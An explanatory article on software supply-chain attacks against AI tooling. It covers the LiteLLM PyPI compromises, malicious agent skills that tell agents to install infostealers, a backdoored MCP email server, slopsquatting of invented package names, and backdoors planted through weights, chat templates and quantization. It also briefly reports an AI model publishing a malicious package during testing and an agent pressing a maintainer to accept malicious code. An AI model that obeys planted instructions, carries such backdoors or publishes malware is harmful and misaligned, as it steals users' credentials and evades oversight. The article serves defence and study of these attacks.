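People and automated systems downloaded the two malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with the package's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations were taking the newest version. The rest presumably requested an older one. The estimate assumes that downloads continued at their usual rate that morning, but it suggests that a very large share of users had nothing to stop them from installing a bad release.

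As on Hugging Face, the download count doesn't give the number of victims. A build pipeline may download the same package many times a day, and some of the machines would have held no useful secrets.

*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* is a first-hand account by Comet, an affected company that makes tools for AI developers. Its staff checked the installation logs of more than 50 code repositories and found two automated jobs that had installed a malicious version. Comet reports that the attack exposed only testing credentials, not customer data. It could establish this because its logs recorded which version each job had downloaded.

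There is also evidence of much wider theft. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Samsung and Cisco. The archive's size strongly suggests that the malware collected a lot of data. But a link to a domain doesn't confirm that the company was a victim. A customer's stolen settings might include AWS addresses, for example, even if nobody had broken into AWS. Each company on Hudson Rock's list needs separate confirmation, such as Comet gave in its own case.

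The malware did not reach users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program and the software it needs, because LiteLLM built the image from fixed versions of its dependencies. Anyone who built their own image that morning and requested the newest version of LiteLLM could have received the malware.

### Recovery, and the next package

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, stopped publishing new versions and hired Google's Mandiant security team to help investigate. It compared its previous 20 releases with the source code on GitHub and found no sign of tampering. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline that separated publishing from the tests and security scans.

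On 27 March, TeamPCP published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for making telephone calls and sending messages from a program. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to stop this attack, longer than the previous one, although a system that gives more weight to trusted reporters quarantined the package automatically. PyPI attributes the theft of both packages' publishing rights to the Trivy compromise, so one compromised scanner gave the attackers access to at least two unrelated projects. Each new set of victims could also include other package publishers, whose publishing rights the attackers could then steal.

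### Two earlier attacks got in by other routes

PyTorch had a similar problem in December 2022, although nobody stole its publishing rights. Its nightly builds, which are unfinished versions for people who want the latest changes, depended on a package called `torchtriton` that PyTorch kept on its own download server. Someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. When Linux users installed a nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, pip fetched the malicious package instead of PyTorch's.

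The PyTorch compromise was a case of dependency confusion, which worked because pip looked for the same package name in two places. The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December. It collected information about the computer, SSH keys and files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The payload ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, and PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The uploader later claimed to be a security researcher. PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called `pytorch-triton` and registered a harmless placeholder under that name on PyPI. It also had to ask PyPI for ownership of the old name, which the attacker's package had taken.

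In December 2024, attackers compromised the Ultralytics package through the project's build process. Ultralytics publishes YOLO, a family of models for recognizing objects in images, and its package had hundreds of thousands of downloads a day. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reported that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency.

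Investigators found that the attacker had proposed a change to the Ultralytics project from a branch whose name contained a command, and an automated job on GitHub ran the command when it processed the proposal. This let the attacker tamper with files that the release job later used, so Ultralytics' own pipeline built and published the malware. PyPI still warns maintainers against letting strangers start such jobs with text the strangers control. TechRadar's early report had said that the attacker broke into an account.

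Ultralytics removed both versions and published 8.3.43. Within days, the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The attacker didn't need the pipeline for these, because they had also obtained an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

### The attacks continued after March

In May 2026, a campaign nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud included malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to the software security company Aikido Security. One was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the French company Mistral AI's own package for accessing its models. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package.

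LiteLLM also sends requests to Mistral's models, but it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's servers directly instead of using the `mistralai` package. Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chipmaker Nvidia, had recommended a similar approach after the March attack, which was to use fewer dependencies and write small custom programs in their place. That works well for a simple web request but would be poor advice for a developer who needs NumPy.

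LiteLLM's second compromise came on 21 October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key to be revoked, but never revoked it.

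The attacker used the key on 10 October. LiteLLM had given the agents a token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organization so that they could propose changes to code. The token gave the attacker control of every repository, and one limited to proposing changes would have been much less useful to them. GitHub didn't require a second login step because the owner had already completed it when creating the token.

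The attacker next ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, and obtained tokens belonging to two engineers. With these tokens, the attacker could use one engineer's account to propose a change or start a release, and the other's to approve it.

The attacker wanted the release pipeline to fetch its code from another repository but couldn't get the change approved under the normal rules, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off. The new source, `Berri-AI/litellm`, differed from the real `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen, which someone reading the pipeline's records could easily have missed.

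Normally, only an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office could approve a release. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker exploited the change, though Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the rule could have been removed with the owner's token anyway.

LiteLLM version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and stayed there until 13:23. Malicious Docker images were available until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. The official images had been safe in March, but this time the attacker controlled the pipeline that built them. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

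The malware again ran whenever Python started, so even checking for it with pip was dangerous, because pip is a Python program. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* repeats the company's advice to delete the malicious files with ordinary system commands before running pip. The payload searched for cloud and database passwords, the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor, and credentials stored in the proxy's database.

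Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Martin writes that the attack probably hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count can't establish that, for the same reasons as in March. Wiz also found that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could reach. This is better evidence of harm than the download count. PyPI had removed the package by then, but the removal didn't protect people whose credentials had already been stolen.

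### Which precautions would have worked?

Developers and maintainers have three well-established defences against attacks like these. The first is pinning, which means telling the installer to use an exact version. PyPI recommends doing this with a lock file that also records each package's hash, so that the installer rejects a different file with the same name and version. A list of version numbers from `pip freeze` doesn't contain hashes, so it gives less protection.

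Maintainers can use PyPI's Trusted Publishers system to name the build job that may publish their project. When the job runs, PyPI gives it a credential that soon expires, so the project has no permanent upload token for an attacker to steal.

The third is a waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. The user sets the installer to ignore anything published in, say, the last three days, in the hope that someone will find a malicious release within that time.

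| Attack | Pinned version and hash | Short-lived publishing credentials | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | Yes, but unsuited to nightly builds | No, the attacker had their own PyPI account | Only at first |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Yes | Only for the second pair of versions | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No, LiteLLM already used them | Yes |

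Pinning has the best record in these incidents, provided the developer made the lock file before the attack. A lock file made at noon on 24 March could have locked in the malware. Pinning would also have helped LiteLLM, which used Trivy, if LiteLLM had specified a commit or a hash. A version tag might not have been enough, since the attackers had moved nearly all the tags on `trivy-action`.

Pinning is also safe only if someone keeps updating the pinned version. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, which was sensible at the time. It later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the proxy checked API keys. Users who had pinned 1.82.6 and never updated it were safe from the malware but vulnerable to this flaw.

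With short-lived credentials, there would have been no permanent PyPI token for the malicious version of Trivy to steal in March. I am not certain of more than that.

LiteLLM's decision to separate its jobs mattered as much as its move to Trusted Publishers, because a malicious program that shares an environment with the publishing job might still get a new credential and use it before it expires.

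Both measures were in place in October, but neither stopped the release. The attacker didn't need to steal a publishing credential because the authorized pipeline published the malicious version. LiteLLM also signed its Docker images, and it acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether that pipeline was building the right code.

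A three-day wait would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. It would have done less against `torchtriton`, which was available for about five days. By 29 December the malicious package was more than three days old, so the wait would not have protected someone who installed a nightly build that day. A one-week wait would have been long enough, but people choose nightly builds to get new code without waiting.

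Companies that scan new packages can detect malware without ordinary users installing it first, so waiting to install a release doesn't necessarily depend on someone else being harmed. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies detected the malicious release in the October attack within six minutes of publication, although it stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half. The March attack is less encouraging, because a bug in the malware revealed it on a user's computer, and PyPI received no report for the first 79 minutes.

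Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. PyPI also notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default.

Even with these precautions, a leaked credential still has to be revoked. Aqua's incomplete clean-up left TeamPCP with access to Trivy, an old token allowed the second round of Ultralytics releases, and LiteLLM had known for months that it had exposed the key that led to its October compromise. After that attack, LiteLLM set out to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. Since 15 November it has also signed its releases without a stored key, so there is one less permanent secret to steal.

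## How do malicious dependencies reach AI agents and coding assistants?

The malicious LiteLLM releases could reach someone only if a person or another package requested LiteLLM. An AI agent can also choose what to install. It may install a program because a skill's instructions call for it, or add a package to a project because the name or description seems to fit. Attackers have published components designed to exploit both behaviors.

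### Why plain instructions can be a payload

An agent is a language model connected to tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. The model's next step depends on the text it receives, which includes the user's request and any skill the agent has loaded. A skill's main file, usually called `SKILL.md`, contains instructions for a task and may direct the agent to other files.

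Suppose the agent that drafts replies for the comment-sorting service loads a skill for tracing late deliveries. The agent follows the skill's instruction to find the order number first, and it may also follow an instruction to install a helper program that is malicious. A virus scanner that examined the skill would find only text, because the program arrives when the agent follows the instructions. The attacker doesn't need a program if the agent can already read a file of passwords and send messages. In that case, the attacker only has to use the skill's text to persuade the agent to read the passwords and send them.

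Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own logged-in accounts without a conventional exploit. The attacker has less control if the agent needs approval before running a command or can't open the password file, and the model may refuse the skill's instruction. Unit 42's claim that installing such a skill gives complete control over the agent's identity is therefore too strong as a general rule.

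### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, became very popular in early 2026. People connected it to their email, calendars and files, and added skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It used an OpenClaw agent for the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills promised video summaries or cryptocurrency tracking, for example, but their documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On Windows, that program could record what the user typed. On a Mac, it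 was Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro also found OpenClaw skills that delivered this stealer.

Much of this tricked people rather than agents. Antiy compares it to ClickFix, a scam that persuades users to copy a harmful command and run it themselves. An agent with permission to run commands could have followed the same instructions. The published counts don't separate the two routes, and they are counts of skills, not infected computers.

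The other six malicious skills that Koi found worked differently. Two searched a prediction market, as advertised, but also opened a reverse shell during the search. Another posed as a weather tool and stole OpenClaw's settings file, which can contain keys for paid AI services. A user who installed no extra programs could still have lost those keys.

Other researchers published different totals, partly because they counted different things. OpenSourceMalware, for example, counted the skills that attackers published in two batches a few days apart.

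| Count | What the researchers counted | Result | Basis for calling them malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Every skill then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | A researcher checked every finding |
| Koi, 16 February update | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 | 824 | Continued scanning, with no individual check described |
| OpenSourceMalware | Skills published from 27 to 29 January and from 31 January to 2 February | 28, then 386 | The skills used the same control server |
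| Antiy, 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones | 1,184 | Analysis of samples, with totals for each uploader |

Antiy's total is higher than the one Koi published 11 days later, partly because Antiy used the upload history and so counted skills that ClawHub had removed. Two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, so the total reflects how quickly those accounts could upload more than how many attackers there were.

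Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the first few weeks. In Koi's first audit, which covered the whole marketplace, the share was 12 percent.

ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills, and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report them. A skill is hidden when more than three users report it, though Antiy gives the threshold as three or more. When Antiy published its count, 60 packages from one uploader were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

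### Skills that changed after people had adopted them

Someone who read a ClawHavoc skill before installing it could have noticed the suspicious prerequisite. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which an early inspection of the skills would have found nothing wrong.

On 2 July 2026 the operator of a GitHub account called `karli-paperclip` copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an organization with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to Paperclip's own, were on skills.sh, Vercel's public skill directory. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the repository in seven places. In it, the attacker told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and described the copy of Paperclip as the only supported one. The program searched more than 100 locations for cloud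 credentials, SSH keys and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills led to the guide through another skill. Splitting long instructions across files is normal because it saves the agent from reading everything at once, but here it also meant that a reviewer who opened only `SKILL.md` would have missed the attack.

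Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and saw the malware arrive and collect credentials. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The malicious instructions had been available for about three weeks, but Zenity's dated observations of the server delivering the malware cover only 16 to 21 July, so it is less clear that the attack worked throughout that time.

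The directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity warns that this total combines installs of several related skills, so it isn't a count of people. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were harmless. Even after that date, an install could lead to infection only if the agent followed the setup guide. Zenity therefore recommends treating the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and investigating further if someone only installed the skill.

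The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. A package called `browser-use-headless`, published on 13 July, lasted less than two hours before someone found the malware in it, and a second, `paperclip-ai`, lasted less than one. The comparison isn't exact, because the packages contained an infostealer and the skills only pointed agents to one. But people and automated systems were clearly looking for malware on PyPI, while the skills stayed on a list of trending downloads for much of July.

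Pinning can help here as it does with packages. A developer who kept a reviewed copy of the whole skill folder from 5 July would not have received the later setup guide. Pinning would not help with a skill that fetched new instructions from the internet each time it ran, since the attacker could change those instructions without changing the folder.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of reserved, empty package names. The article says attackers were keeping the names for later. That may be true, but an empty package doesn't show what its owner intends.

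### A tool server that copied emails

A skill can cause harm only by influencing what the agent does, but a tool server runs its own code, so it can cause harm even while the agent does exactly what the user asked.

In 2025 someone published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through a service called Postmark. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own tool server on npm. The impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that blind-copied users' emails to an outside address.

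OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) describes the same malicious behaviour and marks the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Users of an older version could therefore tell that the server had probably not copied their emails. They still had good reason to stop using it, because the impostor controlled every update.

Koi explains that the agent had no reason to suspect anything, because it asked the server to send an email, and the server added the extra recipient itself and confirmed that it had sent the email. Koi takes this as a sign that the whole arrangement is broken, but a person who used an ordinary email package with the same backdoor wouldn't have seen the extra recipient either. The difference is that an agent may send hundreds of messages before anyone looks at one. Koi put the package's installations at about 1,500 a week, which is not a count of victims.

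### Package names that models invent

A coding assistant uses a language model to write code and often suggests packages that the code needs. Sometimes the model generates a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Researchers call this package hallucination.

When a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the installer usually reports that it can't find it. But PyPI and npm let people register unused names for free, so an attacker can ask a model for code, look for invented names and publish malware under one of them. The next developer who follows the same suggestion installs the malware instead of getting an error message. This attack, called slopsquatting, differs from typosquatting because it works even when the developer copies the suggested name exactly.

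The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), later presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They collected popular programming questions from Stack Overflow and had a language model write coding tasks based on descriptions of the 5,000 most popular Python packages and the 5,000 most popular JavaScript packages. They gave these prompts to 16 models, which produced 576,000 code samples, and checked whether the packages the models named existed.

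Spracklen and colleagues found that, on average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages suggested by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Attackers could register these names, but the figures don't measure how often they do. The researchers also point out that checking whether a package exists can't protect a developer once an attacker has registered its name.

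Newer models from the largest developers invent package names less often than older open-source models did on average. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package mentions were invented. The one open-weight model in the test, DeepSeek V3.2, was within that range.

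Churilov's earlier results were about a quarter higher, largely because Churilov had counted correct code as mistakes. A Python package's import name can differ from its install name. For example, the image-processing package Pillow is imported as `PIL`. Churilov corrected for many such cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries. The original study extracted names in a similar way, so its rates may also be somewhat too high, which would make the newer models' improvement look larger than it is.

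Small models remain much less reliable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named did not exist. This rate pools all the names, so models that named more packages affect it more. The model that named the most packages, with about 1.5 billion parameters, invented 48,330 of its 100,896 names across the full test. Letting the models look up relevant information before answering reduced the Python rate to 11.5 percent.

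An attacker also needs to know which invented names will come up again. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' assistants. Attackers can't register all of those names. For example, four belong to a reserved group of names on npm, and PyPI also blocks some names. More than half of the 104 differ by only one character from a real package's name, so a slopsquatted package may look just like a typosquatted one.

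There is less evidence that attackers are using the technique. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered about six months later. One, on npm, had contained malware that npm removed. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third said it was only reserving the name. Researchers also register such names, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The five models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. Attackers didn't necessarily get those names from a language model, since they may have been ordinary typosquats that the models happened to reproduce. This is still a problem for developers, because the models continue to suggest names that attackers have already used.

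### PromptMink

A coding assistant can also choose a malicious package that really exists. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that ReversingLabs named PromptMink. The attackers published two layers of packages for cryptocurrency developers. The first layer contained useful functions and no malware, but listed packages from the second as dependencies, and these stole passwords, keys and other secrets.

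This arrangement made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers republished its code under a new name the same day and changed the harmless-looking package to depend on it. The package that developers saw could therefore keep its name and reputation. Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

A change made on 28 February 2026, which listed Claude Opus as a co-author, added one of the packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, to a cryptocurrency trading agent called `openpaw-graveyard`. The malware was in `@validate-sdk/v2`, a dependency of that package, so someone who read only the code of `@solana-launchpad/sdk` would have found no malware. Pezo's introduction describes Claude as adding the malicious package itself, but the fuller account shows that the change added a package that depended on it.

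The co-author line is good evidence that someone used Claude to make the change, but it isn't proof, because a person can also type that line into a commit message. The line doesn't show whether Claude chose the package or the developer asked for it by name, whether the developer reviewed the change, or whether an attacker later stole any money. Nothing in it suggests that Claude wrote the malware or knew it was there.

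Pezo believes the attackers deliberately targeted AI assistants. The packages had long descriptions promoting how well they worked, which might influence a model choosing a tool. Pezo also cites a post on Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another, in which an agent explained that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed. The theory is plausible, but the same descriptions would attract human developers, and two examples can't show that the packages fooled AI assistants more often than people.

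There is better evidence that the attackers used AI themselves. One package's instructions still contained a language model's question about whether to disguise them as well. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea, for reasons that include similar server addresses and the same interest in cryptocurrency. These reasons and overlaps with earlier campaigns make the attribution reasonable, but they aren't evidence of Claude's part in the February change.

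### When an AI system is the source

In these cases people published the malware, even if AI helped them write it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI while being tested by Anthropic or on its behalf. The package ran on 15 systems. That number is much smaller than the download counts in other incidents, but more informative, because it counts systems that ran the code.

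It is hard to tell whether the model meant any harm, but the owners of those systems didn't need to know before responding. OpenSSF's definition doesn't require intent either, so it can cover a package that a model publishes during a test.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that an agent had pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had rejected it. Publishing a new package on PyPI doesn't require anyone's approval, but changing someone else's project normally does. That safeguard worked here because the decision still belonged to the maintainer, but in LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker had obtained accounts that could both propose and approve changes.

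## Can a model be poisoned without any malicious code?

A model can be poisoned without any malware in its file. An attacker can alter the model's weights so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. A maintainer can read and reject a malicious code change, but can't review weights that way. The attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the chat template, a short text file or setting that shapes everything the model receives.

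### How a trigger gets into the weights

During training, a program compares the model's output with many examples and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to each one. If the examples that contain a certain phrase also contain a certain response, the adjustments link the two. Examples without the phrase preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. The link is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

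The trigger can be something the user never types. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent credentials to an outsider. After training, the agent gave users the same reply whatever the date, but it also made the extra call when the system date was in 2026. If the agent that drafts replies for the comment-sorting service had this backdoor, a developer who tested it in 2025 would not have seen the extra call.

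Such triggers can be precise. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors in agents activated on more than 94 percent of the queries that contained the trigger. One-word triggers also set off the backdoor by accident on about 1 percent of 5,000 ordinary queries, while triggers of two or more words did so on 0.3 percent or less. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1 percent, so an ordinary quality check would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

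A file scanner finds no program code or malware in the poisoned file, which can have the same layout and size as the clean one and differ only in its weights. Comparing the two files would show that someone had changed the weights, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes them.

An attacker can also edit a model directly to change one fact. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this on GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing, but standard benchmarks didn't detect the change. The researchers uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but didn't disclose the false fact. A user who missed the warning would still have received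 a poisoned model.

### How much poisoned data is enough?

An attacker who can't train the model may still be able to publish documents that its developer later collects as training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents when a model is trained on more data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a model stayed nearly constant. The largest dataset was more than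 40 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share could be about 40 times smaller and still work. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading models, so the result may not extend to them. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and a developer's filters may remove them.

Someone who fine-tunes the model doesn't face this obstacle. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that attackers could exploit to run their own commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones.

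### How a chat template inserts hidden instructions

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template joins the messages and marks who wrote each one. It is a small program with conditions and loops, so a poisoned template is technically code. But it only produces text for the model, and the harmful part can be an instruction in plain English. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that some widely used programs for running models process templates in a restricted engine from which the usual attacks can't reach the operating system.

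The problem is best known in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and template into one file. People often use it to run compressed models on their own computers. The original developers usually release uncompressed weights and volunteers make the GGUF copies, so users depend on a stranger for the template as well as the weights. Safetensors models have the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing that format doesn't remove the risk.

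Pillar Security (July 2025) described poisoned templates. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) then measured how well such templates work in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Their template checked the user's latest message for a particular phrase. If it found the phrase, it put an instruction at the start of the text, ahead of anything the application's developer had written. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

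In one test, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues gave 18 models factual questions with and without the phrase, using both the clean and the poisoned template. Average accuracy fell from 90 percent to 15 percent when the phrase and the poisoned template were used together. Using only one of them changed accuracy by about 2 percentage points. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest.

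The attack also worked on agents. In four trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded 61 percent of the time with one model and 69 percent with another. The rate for Qwen3-8B was only 19 percent, but Fogel and colleagues don't consider this a safety feature. In most of the failed attacks, the model focused on the user's task or reached its text limit while reasoning.

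Defences that look for malicious instructions in emails or web pages didn't help, because the instruction never appeared in either. One defence cut the attack's success rate against a different model from 83 to 36 percent on another benchmark, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

A template is much easier to inspect than weights. A developer can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it with the one the model's original developer published. Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make the model's page display a clean template while the download contains a poisoned one, so the check has to use the file itself. The comparison would raise false alarms, since companies often customize templates for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for a more specific pattern, in which the template adds a new instruction depending on what the user wrote. That would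 have caught both poisoned files they examined, but they acknowledge that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern.

Their poisoned models passed Hugging Face's automatic scans. In June 2025, Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models. As Pillar understood it, both were leaving users to vet the models. Fogel and colleagues later reported that neither had committed to a fix.

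### Poisoned templates on Hugging Face

Early in 2026 there was little sign that criminals were using the technique. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for the data-analysis company Splunk, reduced metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files to roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading and found none that were malicious.

An anonymous, undated audit called *Canary* reached a different result, listing 24 dangerous templates across 185,000 models. Twenty could run code in a vulnerable loader, and four contained only instructions that manipulated the model's output. The clearest of the four was in a repository with "test" in its name. *Canary* doesn't identify the makers or any victims, so these may have been other researchers' experiments.

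Much better evidence came in November 2026. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

Two models from an account called `Mir2k` had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual programs don't read. The trojan did nothing on its own. The attacker uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new template made the model start each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, extracted and launched the trojan. People who downloaded the models before 26 November had the trojan but not the malicious template. These models were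 poisoned, but they also contained ordinary malware.

The other three models, from an account called `timdedid`, contained no such program. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

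The `timdedid` models are confirmed examples of poisoned models offered to the public, but nobody has confirmed an infection. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 482 downloads of them, out of 2,428 for all five by 27 November. Düzgün describes the total as "2400+ Victims" in the title but explains in the article that downloads aren't people. Cornelißen points out the discrepancy in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

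Cornelißen also checked part of the finding independently. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered a `timdedid` model with 173 downloads. Its file hash matched one that Düzgün had published.

### What happens when someone changes the model?

Many people download a model to adapt it, and the adapted version may reach users who have never heard of the original. Fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. *SilentCall* recounts a 2024 experiment in which models with triggers such as the stated year still produced harmful text after safety training. Ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

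More specialized training can help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training. In tests, the method removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This doesn't mean that just any fine-tune will clean a model.

An attacker can design a backdoor to appear only after someone adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. Before adaptation, the trigger caused the attacker's chosen mistake in 0.10 percent of cases in one test, the same as in a clean model. After the user adapted the model with prompt learning, which takes less computation than full retraining, the trigger worked close to 99 percent of the time.

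The researchers tried six published defences on the poisoned models. Two of them rated all six models clean, and most of the models passed overall. A developer should therefore test the adapted model, even if the original passed. BadBone has a practical limit, because the attacker must roughly anticipate the task. In one case, a poor guess made the adapted model almost useless, which its owner would notice.

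Compression can activate a backdoor too. Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. If 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3, an attacker can choose either for the full model without changing the compressed one. By making such choices across billions of weights, the attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this on three language models and nine types of GGUF compression. The reported effect was 88.7 percent for writing insecure code, 85.0 percent for inserting chosen content and 30.1 percent for refusing harmless requests. Someone who compresses such a model could unintentionally release a harmful version.

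The effect of merging on a backdoor is harder to predict. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, so the clean models may dilute the backdoor. But the backdoor may survive if it changed the weights a lot or if the poisoned model makes up a large share of the mixture. As with fine-tuning, the only way to find out is to test the finished model.

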